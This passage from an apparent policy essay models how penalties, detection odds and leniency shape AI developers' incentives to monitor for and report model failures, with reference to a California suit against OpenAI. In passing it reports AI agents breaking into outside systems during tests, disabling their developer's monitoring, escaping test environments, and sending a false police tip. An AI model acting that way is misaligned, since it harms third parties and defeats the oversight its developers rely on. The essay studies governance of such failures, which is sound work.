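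Arlen's argument needs some adjustment before it applies to AI. Arlen assumes that employees behave better because they fear getting caught, whereas a developer's monitoring reduces failures mainly by showing engineers what to repair, so its benefit depends on whether they can repair it. The calculation is otherwise the same. The AI cases so far are civil, but Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, observes that Arlen's reasoning extends to civil liability for wrongs that are hard to detect without the company's help. Hamdani and Klement similarly show that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might discourage monitoring.

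This problem mostly doesn't apply to prevention, because a measure such as a better-sealed test environment stops failures without creating a record of them. A developer could rationally respond to tougher enforcement by both building stronger barriers and reading fewer transcripts.

Arlen and Kraakman propose making part of the penalty depend on whether the company monitored properly, so that a company that did has less to fear from what it finds. California takes a step in this direction by alleging that OpenAI monitored its agents poorly. But courts have to decide what counts as good monitoring, and few have had to do so for a frontier developer. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge this difficulty but argue that even a badly specified duty gets companies to do some monitoring, while liability regardless of care may lead them to do none.

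Pfaff and Sanchirico reached a similar conclusion using a model that doesn't involve employee misconduct. In their model, a company doesn't know what harm it is causing and must pay for an investigation before it can fix anything. An authority that fines the company according to harm will find it hard to get it to make the right decisions about both investigating and fixing the harm.

Suppose a fault causes $10 million of harm, and the authority would catch it with a probability of 20 percent if the company has investigated and 5 percent if it hasn't. If the fine is $50 million, a company that has investigated and leaves the fault alone faces an expected fine of $10 million. That equals the harm, so the company has the right incentive to repair. If it hasn't investigated, its expected fine for the same fault is only $2.5 million. Finding and repairing the fault would spare the public $10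 million of harm but save the company only that $2.5 million, so the company investigates too little.

Faults that are too expensive to repair create a second problem. If the fault in the example would cost $15 million to fix, the company would leave it alone, and the investigation would only have raised its expected fine from $2.5 million to $10 million. This problem may be serious for AI developers, who can't reliably fix every kind of misbehavior they might find. Negligence rules that excuse faults not worth fixing would remove only this second problem.

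In principle, Pfaff and Sanchirico would solve this by setting a higher fine for companies that did not investigate. In the example, that fine would be $200 million, which makes the expected fine $10 million whether or not the company investigated. An authority usually can't see how hard a company looked, so they suggest three signs it could use: how the authority learned of the violation, whether the company disclosed it, and whether the company had left a fault that it would have fixed if it had known.

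The first of these would reverse what prosecutors tend to do. If companies that investigate are more likely to have incriminating documents, an authority that finds one should lower the fine. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, the authority catches 30 percent of firms that investigated and finds a revealing document in 70 percent of those cases. It catches 15 percent of firms that didn't investigate and finds a document in only 20 percent of those cases. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, the expected fine equals the harm for both kinds of firm. (The article gives the first figure as one-third, but the expected fines would not then equal the harm.) California's suit against OpenAI, by contrast, uses the company's own publications about its monitoring as evidence against it.

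Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might disclose its moderate violations to draw attention away from its worst ones. An authority that rewarded AI developers for disclosure by counting published incidents as proof of good faith would encourage them to do the same.

### A developer with ten failures a year

A hypothetical example covers both the decision to look for failures and the decision to report them. A developer has 10 failures a year. The penalty, F, is $50 million per failure, which is far above the caps in the state AI acts but possible under California's older consumer law if a court counted 20,000 affected customers at $2,500 each. The detection probability, p, is 5 percent. Internal detection costs $10 million a year and finds 8 of the 10 failures.

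If the developer doesn't monitor for failures, it expects to pay 10 × 5% × $50 million, or $25 million a year. If it monitors and reports what it finds, and each reported failure draws the full sanction, it pays $10 million for monitoring and $400 million for the eight failures it reports, and expects to pay $5 million for the two it missed. The total is $415 million. On these figures, monitoring and reporting would cost the developer more than 16 times as much as not monitoring.

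To get this developer to look for its failures and report them, an authority must cut the penalty for reported failures by at least 97.5 percent. The developer will report a failure it already knows about only if R is at most p × F, or $2.5 million. It will pay for monitoring only if R is at most $1.25 million, because the savings from each report must also cover one-eighth of the $10 million monitoring bill.

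A higher p makes it much easier to get developers to monitor for failures and report them. If p is 30 percent, the developer reports a known failure when R is at most $15 million and pays for monitoring when R is at most $13.75 million, so a discount of 72.5 percent is enough to achieve both. Outside testers, protected whistleblowers and alert victims all raise p, so they encourage self-reporting even when none of them finds the failure that a developer reports.

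These figures rest on the assumption that looking for failures doesn't affect p. Suppose instead that a failure has a 20 percent chance of coming out if the developer finds and hides it, because there are then records and witnesses. The developer would then report a known failure at any R up to $10 million. But it would still pay for monitoring only if R were at most $1.25 million, because the risk without monitoring would still be only 5 percent. If the authority set R at $8 million, every developer that knew about a failure would report it, but none would pay to look for one, so the authority might see a perfect reporting rate while most failures went unnoticed.

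Money paid to the state is only part of what a visible failure costs. Customers may leave, and journalists may write about the failure for months. Let L be the reputational loss whenever the public learns of a failure, and suppose it is $5 million. A developer that reports now bears R + L for certain, while a silent one bears F + L with probability p, so it reports only if

R + L ≤ p × (F + L).

At 5 percent, the right-hand side is $2.75 million, which is less than L alone, so even a complete waiver of penalties is not enough. R would have to be minus $2.25 million, so the authority would have to pay the developer to report. At 30 percent, the condition holds for any R up to $11.5 million. The table lists all the limits.

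| | p = 5% | p = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected penalties if the developer doesn't look | $25 million | $150 million |
| Highest R at which it reports a known failure | $2.5 million | $15 million |
| Highest R at which looking pays | $1.25 million | $13.75 million |
| Highest R at which it reports a known failure, with reputational loss | None (−$2.25 million) | $11.5 million |
| Highest R at which looking pays, with reputational loss | None (−$3.5 million) | $10.25 million |

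The reputational result depends heavily on the public reacting the same way to a confession and to an exposed cover-up. If exposure after concealment cost the developer $100 million in reputation instead of $5 million, the limit on R at 5 percent would rise from minus $2.25 million to plus $2.5 million, and a waiver would work. People often judge concealment more harshly than confession, so the pessimistic result is the least secure part of the example.

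Large discounts for self-reporting may also do harm even where they increase transparency. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that when deterrence is already weak and misconduct is profitable, these discounts can increase social harm by making the misconduct more profitable. The same problem arises in the example. A developer that doesn't look for failures expects each additional one to cost it $2.5 million. If the authority lowers R to $1.25 million and the developer starts looking, each additional failure costs it only $1.5 million on average (an 80 percent chance of paying $1.25 million, plus a 20 percent chance that monitoring misses the failure and leaves an expected penalty of $2.5 million). The discount increases transparency but cuts the developer's financial incentive to prevent failures by 40 percent. Guerrero and Innes found signs of this trade-off in American environmental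 law, where limited protection for self-audits tended to reduce pollution and sweeping immunity raised it.

Kaplow and Shavell's result that deterrence stays the same therefore doesn't directly apply to a company that must pay to learn about its failures. But the authority can avoid the trade-off by raising F for failures that companies don't report. If F were $75 million and R were $2.5 million, looking and not looking would each cost the developer $37.5 million a year. An additional failure would cost a developer that looks $2.75 million, slightly more than in the original example. Raising penalties for unreported failures can therefore have the same effect as reducing them for reported ones, provided the authority can collect the higher penalties.

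### Visible and opaque developers

So far the example has one developer. Uneven enforcement becomes important when there are two, and it affects prevention and transparency in opposite ways.

Suppose two developers each have 10 failures a year, and the penalty for a punished failure is $50 million. One publishes its test results, lets outsiders in and keeps good records, so each failure has a 50 percent chance of being punished. The other does none of this, and its chance is 5 percent. Preventing one failure saves the visible developer $25 million in expected penalties but saves the opaque developer only $2.5 million. If a safeguard costs $20 million per failure prevented, only the visible developer buys it. So uneven enforcement gives the more visible company a strong reason to prevent failures, even if it weakens other incentives to invest in safety. Anyone who says that suing open developers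 discourages safety has to account for this.

But the visible developer can also reduce its penalties by becoming as opaque as its rival. With 10 failures a year, it expects to pay $250 million, against $25 million for its rival, so the change would save it $225 million a year. It might publish fewer results, keep shorter records or turn outside testers away, all of which cost much less than that.

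How the two incentives compare depends on what prevention costs. If each failure costs $1 million to prevent, both developers will prevent all 10, and neither gains from opacity. If each costs $20 million to prevent, the visible developer spends $200 million on prevention while the opaque one accepts $25 million in expected penalties, so becoming opaque would save $175 million. Opacity saves the full $225 million only when prevention costs more than $25 million per failure. Developers are therefore most tempted to hide the failures they don't yet know how to prevent cheaply, which are also the ones outsiders most need to know about.

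A developer also can't lower p as far as it likes, because a company that its model breaks into may notice, whatever the developer publishes. Suppose victims and others outside its control account for 30 points of the visible developer's 50 percent. Opacity would then reduce p only to 30 percent and save the developer $100 million. The incentive to hide is therefore weaker for a failure like the Hugging Face attack than for the break-ins that Anthropic found in July, which the victims it reached had not noticed.

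Unequal values of p also make it hard to set one discount for everyone. If R is $10 million, the visible developer reports its known failures because staying silent would cost it an average of $25 million per failure, while the opaque developer stays silent because doing so would cost it an average of only $2.5 million. The authority would hear mostly from companies whose failures it had a good chance of discovering anyway, and a public list of reported incidents would make those companies look the most dangerous.

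The penalties also affect competition. Rablen and Samuel analyze self-reporting among rival firms, using a model in which expected fines act like an added cost on each unit a firm sells. They find that self-reporting can raise or lower compliance, depending on how competitive the market is and whether the cost of inspecting a firm grows with its size. All firms in their model face the same chance of inspection. If the chances differed, a firm more likely to be inspected would face higher expected fines, and therefore higher unit costs, than an otherwise identical rival.

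Suppose two developers sell the same service, which costs each of them $40 per unit to provide. The price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for each unit that either sells, and each developer chooses the output that maximizes its profit given the other's output. With no penalties, each sells 20 units and earns a $400 profit. If expected penalties add $10 per unit to the visible developer's costs and $1 to the opaque developer's, the same ten-to-one ratio as before, the visible developer sells about 14 units and earns $187. The opaque developer sells about 23 units and earns $514, more than it would earn if nobody enforced the law. Its market share rises from half to 62 percent, even though it has less reason to prevent failures.

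This result requires penalties that grow with sales. Penalties for failures in testing might be closer to a fixed cost, which would not change prices but would take money that the visible developer could have spent on staff and computing power. Either way, the effect on a company depends on how its penalties compare with its rivals'. If both developers faced the higher penalty of $10 per unit, each would earn $278, and neither would lose business to the other. OpenAI's objection that California singled it out is partly about unequal penalties.

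Some of the money developers spend on staying opaque would be wasted. In work that Rablen and Samuel summarize, the economist Robert Innes showed that firms spend less on avoiding detection when they can self-report for a lower penalty. He also found that firms that self-report always clean up the damage, while firms without that option do so only if caught. For AI, cleaning up would include telling the owner of a compromised system to change its passwords, which a developer can hardly do without revealing its own failure.

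### What the arithmetic leaves out

The developer in the example cares only about penalties and reputation. Such a company would usually have had little reason to search its transcripts and publish the results, as Anthropic did in July. Anthropic may have valued candor for its own sake, expected little or no penalty, or thought that p had risen sharply because OpenAI's announcement two days earlier had set journalists and officials looking for similar cases. Only the last two explanations fit the model, and the public record isn't enough to tell which of the three is right.

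The largest omission from this calculation is probably the developer's own gain from finding faults. A model that breaks into other people's systems during a test is a poor product to sell to a bank, and engineers need examples of a failure to fix it. This gain could easily reverse the conclusion that the developer does better by not looking. Suppose it looks and hides what it finds, and the failures are no more likely to become public than if it had never looked. Its costs rise from $25 million to $35 million, so each failure it finds needs to be worth only $1.25 million to justify the search. If hidden findings have a 20 percent chance of coming out, each needs to be worth $8.75 million, which a company with billions of dollars in revenue might still gladly pay.

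The same gain gives the developer little reason to report failures, because it keeps what it learns from a failure whether or not it tells anyone. At the full sanction, reporting would still cost $47.5 million more per failure than staying silent. The most likely effect of punishing visible failures is therefore a developer that knows a good deal about its models' behavior and publishes little of it.

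The answer could also change if monitoring prevents harm. The example holds the number of failures at 10, but a developer that finds problems early may prevent others. For the opaque developer, secret monitoring pays for itself if it prevents four failures a year. For the visible one, at a p of 50 percent, preventing a single failure saves two and a half times the $10 million cost. Monitoring is worth still more if it might avert a disaster. Avoiding a yearly 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion is worth $50 million, five times the cost of the monitoring. But if the opaque developer had to report everything it found and pay the full sanction for each failure, monitoring would have to prevent nearly all 10 failures to pay for itself.

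Pride and recruitment are also reasons for openness. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for a company that admits its mistakes, and some customers may trust it more. In the model, these benefits make L smaller or even negative, and if they were large enough they could reverse the result about reporting. But with p at 5 percent and a full sanction of $50 million, a report would have to earn the developer $47.5 million in goodwill to be worthwhile for that reason alone. Goodwill is a more plausible reason to report when the penalty is already low.

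The model also understates the problem by treating a company as a single decision maker. Managers pay for monitoring out of this year's budget, while shareholders may pay the fine years later. Admati and colleagues find that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement aimed at the company and at the managers themselves. A manager who expects to leave before a failure comes to light has even less reason to look for it than the company in the model does.

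A legal duty to report failures could reverse the result about reporting, but only if the penalty for breaking it is large. If a developer that conceals a reportable failure owes an extra fine, D, when the authority discovers it, the condition for reporting becomes R ≤ p × (F + D). The state AI acts cap a first fine at $1 million, so at a p of 5 percent the duty raises the limit on R by only $50,000, and only for the few failures that count as critical safety incidents. A European fine of 3 percent of turnover, for a company with €10 billion in turnover, could raise the limit by up to €15 million, enough to change the decision in most versions of the example. Even then, a duty that covers only failures the developer knows about gives it no reason to look for others. If R is above $1.25 million, such a duty can make the developer less willing to look, because it could no longer keep what it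 found to itself.

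## The case for acting on the failures that come to light

People who defend current practice can accept that arithmetic and still think California was right to sue OpenAI. An attorney general who knows that a company's models broke into someone else's servers has a victim, a record of the damage and a duty to protect the public. Other developers may have hidden similar incidents, but declining to sue OpenAI would not expose them. Few people think police should stop ticketing the speeders they see because others get away.

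Supporters of this approach argue that authorities can't investigate everything, and that failures already public are the easiest to prove. They also argue that victims deserve a remedy however the failure became known, and that the whole industry can learn from a single judgment what the law requires.

### Why authorities leave some offenses alone

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, asks how many offenders should go unpunished. The answer is rarely zero, because catching them costs money. He adds up the net harm from offenses, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them, then looks for the chance of conviction and the severity of punishment that minimize the total.

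An authority can spend less on detection if it sets higher fines, because offenders respond to the expected punishment, which is the probability of detection (p) times the fine (F). In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance of detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance. The best policy still leaves some harmful acts undeterred, because stopping the last few would cost more than it gained. A low p can therefore be part of good enforcement, but only if F is high, and the American state AI acts cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

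In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) expected the state to pursue large and repeated offenses harder than small ones. He compared setting a penalty to a statistical problem in which the authority estimates, from a sample of someone's behavior, how likely that person is to offend again. On this view, a developer with a known break-in deserves more attention than one with a clean record.

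The comparison works only if the samples are alike. A developer that checks only a few of its test runs can have a clean record even if its models misbehave often, and an authority that counted incidents would think that developer safer than Anthropic.

Visible failures are easy to prove partly because the harm has already happened. Polinsky and Shavell compare penalizing a risky act with penalizing the harm that follows. If a substandard chemical tank has a 10 percent chance of causing a $10 million spill, an authority can charge $1 million for using the tank or $10 million for the spill. It may struggle to estimate the risk from the tank, but it can measure a spill. Similarly, the chance that a test environment for AI models will leak is hard to estimate in advance, but the harm from a leak can be measured afterward. Penalties for harm must be larger, however, and no company could pay one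 that matched the harm from a catastrophe.

Stigler also warned that agencies need the right incentives. The Federal Trade Commission could report that in fiscal 1966 it inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases over fur and textile labels, but Stigler complained that it had no criterion for judging its own efforts. An attorney general who sues a famous company can also show a result, whether or not other developers become more careful. Visible cases take fewer resources to bring, but this is more an explanation of why authorities choose them than a justification for doing so.

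The argument from precedent is stronger. Shimshack and Ward (2002) note that a regulator may gain credibility with every firm by making an example of one. If a California court ruled on how securely a developer must contain its tests, OpenAI's competitors would learn something about their own duties without being sued. They would learn less from a settlement because, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, settlements hinder the development of precedent and sometimes let defendants keep part of their conduct secret.

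The claim about victims is the hardest to answer. A driver who hits a parked car and leaves a note still pays for the repair, and a developer that reports a break-in should likewise pay for the damage. But this means R can't fall below the compensation owed. Suppose a failure does $10 million of damage, F is $50 million including compensation, and p is 5 percent. Silence costs the developer $2.5 million on average. Even if the state waived every penalty, reporting would cost $10 million, which is $7.5 million more. If p were 30 percent, silence would cost $15 million on average and the developer would report. So compensation discourages disclosure mainly when the victim is unlikely to find out what happened.

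### Watching past offenders more closely

Economists in the 1980s were puzzled that many companies complied with environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation that also supports concentrating on known offenders. In his model, the regulator divides companies into two groups and watches one closely. A company caught violating the rules moves into the watched group and can leave only if an inspector finds it complying.

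Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with these figures, in experimental dollars:

| | Unwatched group | Watched group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of complying for one period | $200 | $200 |
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | $50 | $300 |
| Expected fine | $10 | $150 |
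| If caught violating | Moves to the watched group | Stays |
| If inspected and complying | Stays | 90% chance of leaving |

If companies thought only about the current period, they would violate the rules in both groups, because complying costs $200 and the expected fine is at most $150. But complying also gives a company in the watched group a 45 percent chance of leaving that group (a 50 percent chance of inspection times a 90 percent chance of release). If each period counts for 10 percent less than the one before, that chance is worth about $112, which is more than the extra $50 the company spends to comply, so it complies. Once it leaves, it goes back to violating the rules until an inspector catches it.

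Over time, such a company spends about 31 percent of its periods in the watched group, and it complies only in those periods. The regulator makes about 29 inspections per 100 companies each period. If it spread those inspections evenly and charged every violator it caught the $300 fine, the expected fine would be about $88 and no company would comply. By concentrating the same number of inspections on past offenders, the regulator gets some compliance.

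In this version of the game, the 114 students in the experiment complied 63 percent of the time in the watched group and 11 percent of the time in the unwatched group. The model predicts 100 percent and 0 percent, respectively.

Under the model, authorities have a reason to watch OpenAI more closely after the Hugging Face attack, even if other developers are just as risky. But the extra scrutiny works only if the company can end it by complying. If a clean inspection had a 10 percent chance of ending it instead of 90 percent, complying would no longer be in the company's interest. None of the authorities pursuing OpenAI is known to have said what record would end the extra scrutiny.

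How a company enters the watched group also matters. With the figures above, being in it costs a company about $277 more in the long run than being outside it. If a self-report were enough to put a developer in the group, the developer would bear that cost on top of any fine. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) extended the model so that companies outside the watched group could disclose accidental violations without entering it, and companies inside could use disclosure to get out. In the extended model, companies audited, repaired and disclosed more. Some also polluted more on purpose, because disclosing an accident had become a cheaper way out of the group than cutting pollution.

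Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, showed that a regulator can get the same compliance with fewer inspections than under Harrington's scheme by moving companies into the watched group at random and still releasing them only for good conduct. The regulator then doesn't need to inspect the unwatched group. With the same compliance cost, a top fine of $300 and 31 percent compliance, Harrington's scheme needs at least about 16 inspections per 100 companies each period, and Friesen's needs about 9. Most of the deterrence comes from the conditions for leaving the watched group, so the theory doesn't require authorities to choose their targets by visible failures. But random selection requires the power to inspect a company that has no known failure.

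Friesen also found that targeting has no advantage when the goal is full compliance, because a company that always complies has no reason to fear the watched group. Partial compliance may be tolerable when it means minor lapses in record-keeping, but it is much less tolerable in containing dangerous models, where a single lapse could be a disaster.

*Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation of Harrington's puzzle, in which an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. That could explain the states' apparent decision to leave Anthropic alone, but there is no evidence that any state made such a bargain.

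### Concentrating enforcement or spreading it

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding drivers to work out whether schools should announce what will be on an exam. Suppose a road is 100 miles long, the police can cover 10 miles of it, and speeding is worth $20 a mile to a driver. If the fine is $100 and the police hide, the expected fine is $10 a mile and everyone speeds on the whole road. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down on those 10 miles. If the fine is $300, hiding works better, because an expected fine of $30 a mile stops speeding on the whole road. If the police announced their locations, drivers would still speed on the other 90 miles.

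Concentrated enforcement is therefore better when penalties are too small and staff too few to deter anyone if spread evenly. Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated for those who find the desired behavior costly. American authorities seem to be in this position with AI, since they have few investigators and small statutory fines, and good containment is expensive. They might do best to announce that they will investigate every intrusion into an outsider's systems, and then do so.

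But unlike a driver, who can't move the road, a developer can choose what to publish. Focusing enforcement on intrusions gives every developer a reason to prevent them, but focusing it on companies that publish their intrusions also gives developers a reason to publish less. Developers can't yet tell from the states' choice to pursue OpenAI and not Anthropic whether having an intrusion or publishing one will bring an investigation.

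### Whether leniency makes failures cheaper

Defenders of strict enforcement also object to leniency for developers that report their own failures. If reporting removes the penalty, a developer has less to lose by causing a failure. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences.

*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company that profits from misconduct until it confesses or gets caught. A discount on the fine for confessing ends the misconduct sooner, but the company does more of it in the meantime because it expects to pay less. In the paper's example with the highest fines, a 50 percent discount raises total harm by 17 percent and a 90 percent discount raises it by 47 percent. The company takes its profits for two periods and confesses at the start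 of the third. When fines are a quarter as high, the 90 percent discount reduces harm by only 1.5 percent.

In their model, if the opportunity for misconduct arises only once, a discount can never reduce harm and may increase it. This is because there is no continuing misconduct to cut short, and the company confesses only if doing so lowers its expected penalty.

Lighter penalties for developers that report their own failures don't necessarily weaken deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell show that deterrence is unchanged when the penalty for a self-reported violation (R) equals the probability of detection (p) times the fine for an unreported one (F). Leniency weakens deterrence only to the extent that R is below p × F.

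If the penalty F is $50 million and the chance of detection p is 30 percent, a developer that stays silent about a failure expects to pay $15 million, so it will spend up to $15 million on a safeguard that prevents one. If it can report the failure and pay a reduced penalty R of $5 million, it will spend only up to $5 million on the safeguard, and if the authority waives the penalty entirely, it will spend nothing. At a p of 5 percent, the expected penalty for staying silent is only $2.5 million, so a full waiver sacrifices very little deterrence.

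The objection is therefore strongest for failures that would probably have come out anyway. An authority has good reason to refuse credit to a developer that reports a break-in the day before the victim does, but much less reason if nobody else would have found the failure. A developer can't know in advance which kind its next failure will be, but it knows that intrusions tend to have victims who may notice.

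Moral hazard also matters more for deliberate choices than for accidents. A developer rarely wants its model to escape, but it chooses how much to spend on containment. Stafford reviews economic models by Innes and Anthony Heyes in which lower fines for self-reporting can lead companies to take less care beforehand. The US Environmental Protection Agency limits this problem by still making companies that disclose violations pay whatever they saved by breaking the rules. A developer that skipped $20 million of containment could similarly owe $20 million even after the state waived the punitive part of its penalty. This would make carelessness unprofitable, but the developer would report only if p × F was at least $20 million.

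Leniency can even strengthen deterrence when several parties are responsible for the same failure. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, study a policy that gives the largest discount to whoever reports first, which creates a race to confess. Suppose a developer and an outside testing company cause a failure together and both know about it. If F is $50 million and each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other will report it, silence costs at least $25 million on average, compared with $2.5 million when p is 5 percent. Landeo and Spier's conclusion differs from that of Admati and colleagues because the discount makes silence riskier in this setting but not in Admati and colleagues' one-off case. Many failures inside a developer involve no second company, so the discount would not create a race to report them.

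### Suing over the failure, the statement or the delay

A lawsuit after an AI incident can penalize the failure itself, a false statement about it or a delay in reporting it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's suit targets both the failure, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's statements about safety. The Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic delayed reporting.

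If a developer is liable for a failure only when it was careless, a careful developer can in theory disclose an accident safely. But courts make mistakes, and Polinsky and Shavell explain that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does. Suppose courts hold 80 percent of careless developers liable, and also 30 percent of careful ones. If F is $50 million, being careful then saves a sued developer $25 million on average, instead of the $50 million it would save if courts were always right. A careful developer sued over a failure it disclosed still expects to lose $15 million. A clear precedent on what counts as careful containment would reduce both kinds of mistake, which is a good reason to want a judgment in the California case.

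Penalties for false statements protect honest developers, at least when the statements are specific denials, because a company that hides a break-in can no longer claim a clean record without risk. If a developer says that none of its models has entered an outside system, but knows of three that have, suing it over the denial does not harm honest competitors.

When broad assurances are false, enforcement can fall mainly on the developers that correct them. Suppose two developers both wrongly say that they keep their models under constant oversight. One later publishes a report on gaps in its monitoring, and a prosecutor uses the report to show that the earlier assurance was false. The other publishes nothing, and its assurance goes unchallenged. Only the developer that published the report is likely to be penalized.

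The developers could respond by making better promises, making vaguer ones or never publishing corrections. Only the first response helps the public. A court could encourage it by considering what the developer knew when it gave the assurance and by counting a prompt correction in the developer's favor. SB 53 partly does this by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. Older consumer law is stricter, since California's statute can cover statements that a company didn't intend to be misleading.

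A penalty for delay encourages developers to report quickly, but it can discourage those that have already missed the deadline from reporting at all. Suppose p is 5 percent, F is $50 million and R is $2 million. Silence costs $2.5 million on average, so the developer should report as soon as it finds the failure. If it misses the deadline and owes a $1 million late fee, reporting costs $3 million. Silence costs only $2.55 million on average, even if the late fee is added to the full sanction, so the developer will keep quiet. With these figures, any late fee above about $526,000 makes silence cheaper than reporting late.

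Stigler observed that if the penalty for stealing five dollars is losing a hand, a thief might as well take $5,000. For the same reason, penalties for lateness have to leave a developer better off reporting late than never. These penalties can be larger when p is higher or R is lower.

A deadline that runs from discovery, like California's, gives developers a reason not to search for failures. But if the deadline ran from the incident, a developer that searched old transcripts and found a failure from months earlier would already have missed it. A court could avoid both problems by starting the deadline when a reasonably careful developer would have found the failure, though it would first have to decide what counts as careful monitoring.

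Penalizing specific lies and outright concealment protects developers that disclose honestly. But honesty becomes riskier when a company's own corrections can be used as evidence to penalize it for broad assurances, or when late disclosure carries a large flat fee.

### Which failures surface anyway

Much of the worry about transparency disappears if failures become public whatever the developer does. Victims can disclose a failure themselves, as Hugging Face did when it announced its breach before OpenAI had said anything. If victims and other outsiders bring p to 80 percent and F is $50 million, silence costs the developer $40 million on average, so any discount of more than 20 percent makes reporting cheaper. Authorities can therefore sue over failures like this without making developers much less candid.

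But even failures with victims often stay hidden, as the break-ins that Anthropic reported in July did at first. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large public companies are detected, and note that detection often depends on chance events such as a plane crash or a whistleblower speaking out.

The argument does not hold at all for failures inside a developer. When OpenAI's agents disabled the company's monitoring, the evidence was in its internal systems, and no outsider had lost anything. The argument also fails for near misses, such as a model that escapes a test environment but is stopped before it reaches anyone else's computer. Nobody outside the company has a reason to complain about such an incident, although it may reveal the same weakness as a break-in would.

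Other failures have no identifiable victim, or none who could trace the cause. Thieves might copy a model's weights and use them quietly for years. A model might give thousands of people slightly dangerous advice without any of them connecting it to what happened later. Even the Philadelphia police, who received the false tip, would have had trouble telling that an AI model in a test had sent it. If p is 1 percent for failures like these and F is $50 million, a developer reports only when R is $500,000 or less.

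Acting on a visible failure can bring some of these hidden ones to light. California's investigation of the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to admit to more than 80 losses of control. A subpoena over one incident can therefore raise p for the other failures in that company's records, but not for those at a developer whose failures have all stayed internal.

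## The case for compulsory reporting and independent checks

People who favor compulsory reporting can accept that California sued OpenAI over a failure everyone knew about, but they object that OpenAI's competitors can mostly decide whether the state hears about their own failures. They propose raising the detection probability, p, for every developer by requiring reports and sending in outsiders to check them.

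Voluntary disclosure has a poor record. A Stanford group that tracks AI transparency found that only three of 13 companies regularly report incidents, and that the average transparency score it gives companies had fallen over the previous year, according to CalMatters (2025).

In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is fair for Anthropic's three incidents but less so for OpenAI's, since Hugging Face announced its own breach first. Freedman and Hadfield point out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly, and they want licensed outside organizations to verify AI developers' safety work. Freedman has a stake in this idea because he heads Fathom, the nonprofit that developed it, though Fathom takes no money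 from AI companies.

California's SB 53 was supposed to include some checking. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues traces the law to the "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies verify their claims. The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen both outside assessment and incident reporting.

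So far the state has trusted companies more than it has checked them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Relying on these channels is what makes enforcement uneven, so a compulsory law can still catch mainly the companies that people already have reason to ask about.

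### Reporting more kinds of failure

Arnold and Llerena predicted that companies offering information would draw more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They would start by widening the duty to report. Developers would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Whether they had to report other events would depend on how much officials could learn from them. Developers would report anything unexpected, anything that revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, and anything that exposed a failure of their safeguards.

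Compulsory reporting would cover near misses, which have no victim to report them. It would also cover unreleased models, such as one of those that attacked Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena argue that laws built around a model's release focus on the wrong stage, because developers are the first to use their most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

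The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would adopt part of this. It would apply to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California. Its definition of a critical safety incident has the same four branches as the state laws, but incidents involving stolen weights or loss of control would not have to cause death or injury to qualify. Damage to property would include intangible property, which presumably covers data.

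Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of learning of it. It might also have had to report each of the 80 or more other losses of control that it allegedly admitted to California. This is uncertain because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Arnold and Llerena warn that the concept is hard to pin down, and they would make it a sufficient but not necessary condition for reporting an incident.

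Hiding an incident would also cost more. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that concealed a reportable incident for 100 days could owe $100 million. If p is 5 percent, the expected fine is $5 million, compared with $50,000 for the one-time fine in the state acts.

The FRONTIER Act is a long way from becoming law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two cosponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends on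 January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Making developers look

A wider duty to report has no effect on a developer that never looks for its failures, because the FRONTIER Act's reporting deadline, like those in state laws, depends on what the developer knows.

Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the risk assessments on which reports depend. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. These would have to cover how a developer identifies incidents. The Under Secretary could, for instance, require developers to search the transcripts of every test in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic identified three incidents within about a day of starting such a search in July, which suggests that the rule need not be burdensome.

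Minimum standards help because an authority doesn't need to find any of a company's failures to prove that the company didn't search for them. An inspector only has to ask for the search results.

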